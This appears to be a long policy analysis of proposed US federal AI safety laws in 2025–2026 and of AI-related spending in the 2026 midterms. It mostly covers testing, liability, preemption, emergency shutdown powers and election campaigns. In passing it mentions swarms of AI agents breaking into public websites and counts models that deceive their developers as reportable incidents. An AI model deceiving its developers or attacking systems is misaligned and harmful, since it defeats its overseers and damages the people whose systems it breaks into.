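MIRI's author also wanted the plan for Congress to say how the United States could be sure that nobody abroad was building superintelligence unsafely, probably through international agreements that each side could verify. The bill would not require such agreements, but a domestic testing programme could help with them, because a government that knows how to inspect its own developers has something to offer in negotiations.

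Opponents mostly objected that the bill would lead to licensing. Dean Ball, who had left the White House after helping to draft the Action Plan, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*. Reason argued that making AI tools safe would take time and money that developers could otherwise use to keep the United States ahead. It also said that Hawley exaggerated how soon AI would replace workers.

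"Veto" overstates the department's power under the bill, because it could not reject a model for being dangerous. But an official could delay a release for months by repeatedly asking for more documents or never finishing a test, and a developer can lose its lead in that time. The sponsors could meet much of this objection by giving the department a fixed period, such as 60 days, after which the company could release the model. They would then have to decide what should happen if the tests had found something alarming, which the current text leaves unsettled.

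Coyle called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to become an active one, and noted that nothing in it would prohibit the department from regulating. An agency generally needs authority from Congress to regulate, so the lack of a prohibition matters less than Coyle suggests. The bill's required plan for licensing and oversight is better evidence for Coyle's prediction. MIRI's author expected much the same development and welcomed it. They disagree less about how S. 2938 would work than about whether the country should end up licensing frontier models.

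Coyle also complains that the bill does not limit how the department may share what developers give it, either on its own initiative or in response to Freedom of Information Act requests. This complaint is harder to answer. The Act already exempts trade secrets and classified material, so a journalist could not use it to obtain a model's weights, but the bill sets no rules on which other agencies could have them or how the department must store them. The department's copy of each model would give spies another target, although the programme is meant to reduce the risk of theft.

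### Suing developers: the AI LEAD Act

On the same day as S. 2938, Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a bill that would apply after an AI system has injured someone rather than before its release. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would treat AI systems as products and let people injured by them sue the developers in federal court. The U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue.

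A claimant could win by proving that the developer designed the system without reasonable care, that the developer gave inadequate warnings, that the system did not live up to an express promise, or that the system was unreasonably dangerous when it left the developer's control. The last ground is strict liability, so the developer would be liable even if it had taken every possible care. To prove careless design, the claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

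The bill also covers businesses that use AI made by others. For example, a patient might sue both a clinic and the developer of the clinic's chatbot over dangerous advice the chatbot gave. If the developer is in court and can pay, the judge would have to dismiss the clinic from the case, unless the clinic had substantially modified the chatbot or deliberately misused it. If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the reach of American courts, the clinic could have to pay instead. This would give buyers a reason to ask who made a system and whether its developer could pay for harm it caused.

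The AI LEAD Act has no computation threshold and covers nearly any software that makes predictions or recommendations. Its findings mention teenagers who died after using chatbots, and Durbin previewed the bill at a hearing where three parents testified. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* lists Encode, Fairplay, ParentsRISE! and lawyers' groups as endorsers. Adam Billen of Encode argued that Congress had made a mistake by shielding social media companies from liability and should not repeat it with AI.

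Some of the bill's provisions would also matter for frontier models. It counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a product's design, which would make it harder for a developer to deny responsibility for an ability it had not intended. It would also treat a product as defective if it broke an applicable safety statute. If Congress passed both of Hawley's bills, a victim could argue that a model released without federal testing was automatically defective. But lawsuits are a poor remedy for a catastrophe, and a claimant without access to a developer's research would find it hard to prove that a safer design was available.

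The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. It would also allow suits over injuries that happened before it became law, with a four-year time limit. The National Law Review noted that this raises due process questions, since companies would face liability under rules that did not exist when they acted.

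### Protecting employees who speak up

Both of those bills depend on information that developers have and outsiders usually lack. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is meant to help some of that information reach outsiders. Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, introduced it in May 2025 with senators from both parties, including Hawley, Blackburn and the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons. Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a House version.

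The act would bar AI companies from punishing employees or contractors who report certain problems to the government or to their own managers. A worker who faced retaliation would first file a complaint with the Labor Department and could go to court if the department did not decide in time. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. Companies could not use confidentiality agreements to make workers give up these rights.

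Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. They would help little at a frontier developer, because federal law has so few rules on catastrophic risk that an employee may see something very dangerous that is legal. Grassley's bill therefore also protects employees who report a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, or security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology. Of the three bills, it would require the least of companies. It would also make S. 2938 easier to enforce, since an employee could safely tell the Energy Department that the company had withheld a test result.

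| Bill | How it would work | Lead sponsors | Last known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Compulsory federal testing programme before release | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Senate Commerce Committee |
| AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) | Lawsuits after harm | Durbin (D), Hawley (R) | Senate Judiciary Committee |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Protection against retaliation | Grassley (R), Coons (D) | In committee |
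| House kill-switch bill | Shutdown mechanism and federal power to order its use | Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Introduced July 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban on superintelligence and pause on advanced AI | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Introduced September 2026 |

### Kill switches and a ban

Lieu and Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill after the Hugging Face attack, as Baeza Garcia reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). It would require the most powerful models to have a shutdown mechanism and let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to use it. S. 2938 does not include that power. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, also proposed a kill switch, but companies would control it.

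Kennedy planned to ask the Senate on 16 September 2026 to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that avoids committees and debate but fails if a single senator objects. He told Everett and Gold (*Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026) that any other AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterms and probably in the weeks after. No kill-switch requirement appears to have become law by early December.

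Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went much further that month with a bill to ban superintelligence. It would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal AI department. The bill had no Republican sponsor, although Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck had signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence a year earlier. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

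### Why sponsors from both parties were not enough

S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chair, Ted Cruz, had led the attempt to block state AI laws. Neither Hawley nor Blumenthal sits on that committee. Marsha Blackburn, a committee member, became a cosponsor in March 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), Blackburn, as a subcommittee chair, might have enough influence to get the bill considered, but the industry's opposition could still stop it.

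The Hawley–Blumenthal bill had two known cosponsors, Blumenthal and Blackburn. By June, Blackburn was the only one of the committee's 28 members to have joined, and the bill had not moved since its introduction, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. There was still no sign of a markup in early December, and the bill will lapse in January.

Hawley and Blumenthal had more success in the Judiciary Committee, where both are members. It unanimously approved the GUARD Act, their bill on children's chatbots. Child safety was probably the main reason, but it helps when sponsors can press their own chair for a vote. A committee seat doesn't guarantee a vote, however. Durbin is the Judiciary Committee's senior Democrat, and his AI LEAD Act was still waiting there in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*.

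Committees did act on AI bills that required less of developers. The House Science Committee considered ten in one session and approved measures such as guidelines for making federal data usable by AI, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*. It also adopted some Democratic amendments by voice vote. Members of both parties could evidently work together on AI when the chair scheduled a vote and the bills did not restrict frontier developers.

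The stronger bills had their best chance in September 2026. Jacob Coxon's resignation had made extinction risk front-page news, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for a slowdown. LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) that OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on S. 2938. They cited swarms of AI agents that had broken into public websites, and said industry-led evaluations were not enough.

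Republican leaders were not persuaded. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could "self-police" and warned that a moratorium, which S. 2938 would not have imposed, would make the country lose its edge over China. According to Solender in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), he also signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that ran past the election. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that the government already had tremendous power over the companies. A Republican who voted for compulsory testing would have contradicted the president a few weeks before an election.

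John Thune, the Senate majority leader, wanted a different bill from Hawley's and was negotiating it with Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Rozen reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) that their draft would make companies responsible for designing safe products and give federal courts a role. Cruz therefore had his own bill to promote in the committee that held Hawley's. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the talks. She wanted independent testing and strong federal standards, and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard.

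The number of bills made it harder to pass any of them. Roll Call found that none had a critical mass of support, and neither party had agreed on a plan. Bipartisan sponsorship shows only that two or three members agree, and members disagreed about which department should be in charge, whether testing should be compulsory, who should control a shutdown and what should happen to state laws. With only weeks available, leaders who doubted the need for any law did not have to argue against a particular bill.

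Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, gave a simpler explanation: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him alongside Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, who listed Congress's other unfinished business and asked whether anyone really expected it to get AI done. Solender similarly points out that Congress passed large bipartisan laws after the pandemic and the January 6 attack. But many members saw September as such a moment, and Congress still passed no law. Alarm may be necessary, but a bill also needs support from the majority's leaders and a president willing to sign it.

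### What the bills did achieve

S. 2938, which had a Republican as its lead sponsor, proposed compulsory testing of frontier models about six months before Anthropic announced Mythos. When White House advisers began to discuss reviewing models before release, they could not easily dismiss the idea as a Democratic one. The bill probably did not influence what they did, because officials were responding to the model's abilities and chose a voluntary programme run by a different agency. In September 2026, Hawley described the bill as a way to put "a little more process" around tests that the administration was already doing informally. His description understates a bill that includes a fine of $1 million a day, but it gives cautious Republicans an easier reason to support it.

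A new draft could fix the problems that MIRI and Coyle identified in the bill, such as internal use and the security of the materials. Cantwell published her own framework for catastrophic risks in October, on the same day that a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. She would be in line to chair the Commerce Committee in January, so mandatory testing could get the hearing that Cruz never gave it, though perhaps not in Hawley's version.

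By then, Hawley had turned part of his attention to data centres. After the midterms he urged Republican senators to legislate before they lost their majority, and his proposals included a national moratorium on data centres, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). In February, he and Blumenthal had introduced a bill to stop data centres from raising household electricity costs. Neither the moratorium nor the bill would require anyone to test an AI model, though both causes are popular.

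Senators can also investigate a company without passing a bill. In September Hawley told Sam Altman that a Senate subcommittee planned to examine OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack, and sent him 16 questions to answer by 1 October. In the House, Lieu and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, want a select committee on AI with the power to issue subpoenas. It could demand some of the documents that S. 2938 would have required developers to hand over, but Democrats on the existing committees would first have to agree to share their authority.

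## Proposals to trade federal safety rules for limits on state law

In 2026, two House members offered a bargain to Republicans who wanted to stop state AI laws and Democrats who wanted federal safety rules. Frontier developers would have binding federal duties, and states could no longer impose some duties of their own. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, according to Bullock. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed.

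On 4 June they published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text that sponsors circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. Two more members from each party joined them. Most of the draft's 269 pages deal with education, jobs and research, but the opening title would have created the most detailed federal rules for frontier developers yet proposed in Congress.

### What the June draft would have required

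The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) takes its threshold of 10^26 operations and most of its definition of catastrophic risk from the state laws. To count as a frontier developer, a company would also need more than $50 million in revenue the previous year, so very small companies would be exempt from even the basic duties that California gives them. The heavier duties would start at $500 million, as they do in the states.

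Large developers would have to publish a safety framework within a year of enactment and then follow it. The Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for these frameworks. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, and to the police within 24 hours if someone's life was at risk. Theft of model weights would count as an incident even if nobody had been hurt, which is stricter than California's rule. But the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that the draft leaves out California's category for models that deceive their developers.

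State attorneys general could request the incident reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules. Trahan's office argued that this would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure" (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*). Fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately.

The draft's main addition to the state template was a requirement that large developers be reviewed every six months by an "independent verification organization", a private auditor licensed by CAISI. Unlike the auditors in Illinois, these auditors would also judge whether the company's precautions were good enough, as Scott Wisor had wanted.

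The test for "good enough" is that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose an auditor believes that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a $500 billion disaster. The expected loss is:

0.001 × $500 billion = $500 million

If the auditor expects $2 billion in benefits, the model passes. The draft does not explain how to put a value on deaths or whether a developer's profits count as benefits, so two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. NetChoice, the technology trade group, generally supported the effort but objected to an "aggressive auditing regime", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

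Both the federal duties and the limit on state law would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them, but the limit on state law would start first. If the act had become law on 1 January 2027, states would have lost their frontier laws that day, while developers would have had until 1 January 2028 to publish frameworks and hire auditors. The main federal duties could therefore have applied for as little as two of the three years of preemption.

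### What counts as regulating development

The draft would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development means what a developer does before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it meets safety thresholds for release. States could still enforce general laws and laws on activities after a model becomes available.

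Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws and preempt two other California laws, one of them only in part. Roll Call noted that the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the frontier laws would remain in force, but the draft would have barred states from enforcing them.

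No earlier federal statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so judges would have no direct precedent. Bullock thinks the phrase is narrower than "relating to", which can displace any state law with a connection to the subject. But it seems broader than the wording of the CAN-SPAM Act, the federal law on commercial email, which displaces a state law only if that law "expressly regulates" such email. Courts could therefore ask either whether the state law's wording sets rules for developing models or whether the law has that effect in practice.

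Under a test based on wording, most of California's SB 53 would be preempted, because it requires developers to describe how they evaluate models and decide whether to release them. California's AB 2013 is a closer case. It concerns training, since it requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but it does not specify how to train models. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) would probably lose its bans on developing certain systems, including ones intended to produce child sexual abuse material, because those bans explicitly regulate development. Idaho's chatbot law would survive, because it places its duties on companies that operate chatbots.

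If state laws were judged by their effect, SB 53 and the Texas bans would still be preempted, and Bullock thinks AB 2013 almost certainly would be too. AB 2013 requires companies to summarise their training data, which they can do only if they keep track of it while training, so the law affects development.

The status of Idaho's law then becomes uncertain. An operator can use an on-screen notice to tell minors that they are talking to AI, without changing the model. But the law also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating emotional dependence. If instructions or a filter added after training are enough, the rule concerns deployment. If the operator has to fine-tune the model, the rule looks more like regulation of development, and the draft treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as its developer. Whether this child safety law survives could therefore depend on expert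 evidence about the best way to change a chatbot's behaviour.

Bullock expects courts to look at a state law's effects. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court considered California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. Federal law barred states from adding rules for slaughterhouses, and the justices struck down the ban as applied to federally inspected ones. They reasoned that states could otherwise impose any rule on a slaughterhouse by calling it a rule about sales. A state could similarly describe a rule about training as a rule about which models companies may offer. The analogy is good but not conclusive, because the AI draft expressly protects laws on deployment, and a judge would have to give that protection some meaning.

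This uncertainty was politically damaging. The bill addressed engineered pandemics and cyberattacks, but it could have overridden state bans on AI made for child abuse, and it included no child safety rules to replace them.

### What the FRONTIER Act changed

On 23 July the same six members introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, which left out the education and workforce provisions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops the phrase "specifically regulating" and lists three subjects on which states could not impose new substantive obligations on developers. These are disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and assessments of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. The bill separately protects state laws on harm to minors. On a plain reading, the four state laws would fare as follows:

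| State law | June draft, judged by wording | June draft, judged by effect | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Mostly displaced | Mostly displaced | Mostly displaced |
| California AB 2013 | Arguable | Displaced | Probably survives |
| Texas TRAIGA's bans on developing certain systems | Probably displaced | Displaced | Probably survives |
| Idaho chatbot law | Survives | Uncertain | Survives |

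This is close to the one-for-one replacement that Bullock had asked for with the June draft. States could even keep some room to go further. A state ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, like the one in New York's first RAISE Act, might still be allowed because it is not obviously about disclosure, auditing or incident reports. But states could not require licences for models, because the bill lists approval requirements under auditing.

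The new wording still has gaps. The incident-reporting clause covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", not only catastrophic ones. If a state required developers of medical AI to report injuries to patients, a company could argue that the bill forbade the requirement. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* warns that the bill could reach laws protecting patients and consumers in this way.

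The new bill also dropped the three-year limit, which Trahan's office had presented in June as a way to force Congress to stay engaged. ARI objected that the bill would permanently restrict states. The federal duties would also become permanent, which partly answers the objection, but a future Congress would have to pass a law to restore the states' powers.

The sponsors replaced the revenue test with one that combines revenue and spending on AI development, both measured over three years. A large developer would need more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, while a "very large" one would need more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion. This would cover a company that spends heavily and sells little, although one with almost no sales would still escape the main duties. Large developers would have to hire an auditor every year to check that they follow their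 frameworks. Only very large ones would need licensed assessors to judge whether the precautions were adequate.

Other changes made the bill stricter. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and deceptive behaviour by a model could count as one. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would have to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days. But this official could only raise the computation threshold, and covering some of the best new models would require lowering it, since developers had begun to build them with fewer than 10^26 operations.

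The most important addition was an emergency power. If a frontier model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development, its release or its use inside the company. The order would work in stages:

- A provisional order takes effect at once and lasts up to 45 days.
- The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
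- A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after a new finding of imminent risk.
- The company can challenge a final order in federal court in Washington.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Unlike the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the power could apply to a dangerous test before any customer had access to the model, because it covers internal use.

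The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This addresses Bullock's complaint about the improvised order on Fable 5. A future administration could still cite a different reason and try to use export controls, but a court could examine whether that reason was genuine.

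The FRONTIER Act had five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). One of them, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, called the bill imperfect but wanted something that could "actually pass this Congress" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The bill appears to have had no committee hearing or markup by early December, and it will lapse in January.

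### Whether to accept the bargain

Bullock supports a bargain because he thinks states cannot do some things well, such as overseeing auditors. Under the Illinois law, companies choose and pay their own auditors. He expects auditors to compete by causing their clients the least trouble, and Illinois gave no agency explicit power to write rules that would prevent this. A federal regulator could license auditors, set minimum standards and bar lenient ones.

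Elon Musk often warns about superintelligence, yet his company xAI complies with California's law by publishing what Bullock calls a "barebones" safety framework. New York's new office might demand a better one, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise software companies across the country as closely as the Commerce Department could.

Brad Carson of ARI called preemption in the June draft a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor of state law into a federal ceiling. He argued that states had protected people from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. ARI had already begun running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI proposed that a national law should protect people at least as much as the state laws it preempts.

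Blocking future state laws was arguably a greater loss than overriding existing ones. Models will probably become more dangerous between 2027 and 2029, and states may then be willing to pass laws that were politically impossible in 2026. Bullock also considered this the more important problem. He thought the June draft's federal rules were the best yet proposed, but judged the draft as a whole worse than no law. He and Carson both opposed it, though Bullock would have accepted a version that replaced only equivalent state rules.

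The FRONTIER Act came much closer to that, and some sceptics changed their minds. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes audits of frontier AI, had criticised the June draft but called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Carson welcomed the improvements and credited the sponsors for the emergency power, but still opposed the preemption clause. He also objected that the bill let developers decide whether a risky model's benefits justified releasing it.

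Carson's most practical objection was that preemption would begin at once, while the new audit market would take years to build. If the bill had become law on 1 January 2027, large developers would have needed frameworks and compliance audits a year later, about when Illinois's audits are due to begin. If Commerce had licensed its first assessor at the start of 2028, the largest developers would have had until 2029 to hire one to judge whether their precautions were adequate. No state requires these assessments, so preemption would not have displaced any. But states would have lost their own framework and reporting rules before the federal duties began, which the sponsors could have avoided by delaying preemption until then.

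Either bill would also have depended on Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department to write good rules. Bullock admits that Lutnick might not make this a priority, but thinks the legal powers would be worth having when officials wanted to use them. That is a reasonable argument for creating a federal regulator but a weaker one for preemption, because states would have to stand aside during the years when the regulator did little.

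Congress could build federal expertise without preempting state laws, by funding a regulator and letting it license auditors. The bargain offered preemption to win Republican votes, so its value depends on whether a bill without preemption could pass. By September, most of the organised safety movement had rejected the bargain. ARI (2026) published a letter to Senate leaders in which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, the Future of Life Institute and many consumer groups set out their minimum terms for a federal law: government safety standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor that let states go further. The conservative Institute for Family Studies also signed.

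### Federal floors after the midterms

On 19 November, about two weeks after Democrats won control of the next Congress, Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act with a federal floor. The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah released an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The outline also included a floor. If a federal law of this kind required incident reports within 72 hours, California's 15-day deadline would no longer matter, but New York could still shorten its own deadline to 48 hours.

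By 4 December the SAFE AI Act had become a full discussion draft, and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Schiff's bill goes furthest, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Trahan's is the least prescriptive. None would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

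Sponsors are now willing to propose bills without preemption, but those bills may not get enough votes. Obernolte had wanted preemption from the start, so a bill without it gives him and other Republicans less reason to help. Maloy's support is encouraging for safety groups, particularly because the White House had opposed a frontier bill in her state. But any of these bills will still need Republican votes in the Senate, and Republicans could again ask for preemption in exchange for their votes. Safety groups would then have to decide how much to give up for a law that could pass.

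The administration may also have made federal safety rules less valuable as a concession from Congress. Trump's Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. If companies comply, supporters of a federal law could argue that mandatory audits would add little to company costs. Opponents could reply that a law is unnecessary, although a later president could drop the demand as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order.

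Senators are also divided over whether to create a select committee on AI, like the one that Ted Lieu and Bill Foster want in the House. All three bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, so they would normally go to the Senate Commerce Committee, where Maria Cantwell is in line to take over from Ted Cruz. A select committee could bring together members who now work on AI in separate committees. But unless the Senate gave it the power to send bills to the floor, it could only investigate, and the Commerce Committee would still decide which of the three bills got a vote.

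## Election spending by AI safety groups and their opponents in 2026

In August 2025 Leading the Future, the technology industry's network of super PACs, launched with about $100 million to influence the elections of legislators who sponsor AI rules. It borrowed its method from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a very large fund, attacking candidates who support regulation the industry opposes, and giving money to actual or potential allies in both parties.

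Such a fund can affect legislation before buying any advertising, because a legislator who expects to face a million-dollar campaign may drop a bill. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the network's aims included blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who promoted them. In November 2025 the network named its first target, Alex Bores, a New York assembly member who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

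Safety advocates got involved in elections largely to counter this threat. Brad Carson of ARI started Public First with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah.

### The networks, their donors and their advertisements

Leading the Future supports Democrats through Think Big, and Republicans through American Mission. Public First supports Democrats through Jobs and Democracy, and Republicans through Defending Our Values. Both networks accept some safeguards, including protection for children online. They disagree most about whether a single federal standard should override state laws.

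Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its backers included Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, the Brockmans and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir.

Anthropic gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, the non-profit in the rival network. According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy. Anthropic barred the group from spending the money on elections, but a non-profit with $40 million for public education can ask its other donors to pay for campaigning. Public First Action does not disclose its donors, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief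 executive, also gave $1 million of his own money to the network's super PACs.

Two smaller committees also opposed the industry's candidates, but for different reasons from the safety groups. Guardrails Alliance draws support from technology workers and from unions of teachers and professors. Tomorrow Together is led by Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy. Gage classes both committees as populist because they object mainly to who controls AI and want to make the industry's money a liability for any politician who accepts it. Some trackers still count their spending as "pro-safety".

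Alliance for a Better Future is harder to classify because it had announced a campaign to protect children from AI, but Gage lists it as an ally of Leading the Future. In Kansas, the alliance paid for an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit", according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

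Many of the industry's advertisements barely mentioned AI. American Mission spent about $372,000 on one that called Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". The advertisement's only reference to AI was his support for technology investment to "defeat China", The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. In New York, Leading the Future attacked Bores over his former job at Palantir and the company's work for the federal immigration agency, although a founder of Palantir also backed the network.

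Opponents of the industry talked about AI more openly, but they usually focused on data centres. Government That Works, a group supporting Democratic Senate candidates, ran an advertisement calling South Carolina's Republican senator, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline" (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). Graham had taken her late brother Lindsey's seat in July and had said in a debate that the country needed to build data centres. At least one campaign did mention extinction, in a Montana advertisement that featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause it.

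### The New York primary

Bores ran in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total for the two networks, $21.3 million, perhaps because the two counts treat allied committees differently. That lower total is 42% of the $50.7 million that Sledge found the networks had spent on all primaries.

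Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. Leading the Future did not claim that the industry had made an example of Bores, the author of an AI law, though that is an obvious reading of the result. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

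Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that Leading the Future's attacks on Bores had backfired. He said Bores had been polling in single digits before the network entered the race, and that the reaction to the attacks brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. The network did not celebrate Bores's defeat, which Calvin took as a sign that it knew it had not caused the loss. His account probably overstates the attacks' effect, because Public First's $15 million must also have made Bores better known.

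The race is a poor test of how voters feel about AI safety because Lasher, who won, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. The candidate whom Leading the Future helped to defeat also supported the act.

The result could still discourage other state legislators from sponsoring similar laws, because they now know that the industry may spend $8 million opposing their next campaign. Safety donors showed that they could spend nearly twice as much in reply, but they could not do that in every district. Legislators can take some reassurance from Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose frontier AI bill the White House had opposed. He criticised AI super PACs during his state Senate campaign and won on the same day that Bores lost.

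After June, the networks spent much less on close races. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of the direct spending he analysed had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told him that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The November results

Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races and lost all of them, by Gage's count. Public First's results divided almost entirely by party.

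| Committee or network | Candidates it supported or opposed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Backed Darline Graham (South Carolina Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana) and Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) | All three lost |
| Public First, Democrats | Backed Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania) and Scott Wiener (California) | All four won |
| Public First, Republicans | Backed Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) and Pete Ricketts (Nebraska Senate) | Only Ricketts won |
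| Tomorrow Together | Opposed six Republicans, including Senators Jon Husted (Ohio) and Roger Marshall (Kansas) | All six lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed Husted, three other Republicans and one Democrat | All five lost |

The table leaves out Leading the Future's wins in safe seats and its support for Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat. Moskowitz, the industry's candidate, beat Singer, the safety network's candidate. Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a seat in Congress.

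Gage's tally of "11 for 11" for the populist committees includes Husted twice because both opposed him. The committees defeated ten people, nine of them Republicans.

Published spending totals differ because they measure different things. White's total of $250 million combines AI and cryptocurrency spending. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) puts the crypto share at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI. This is consistent with the $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats that Stan took from White's tracker. Gage, using another tracker, reports $72.3 million by 6 November, with $27.9 million spent by the industry's side and $44.4 million by the safety and populist committees.

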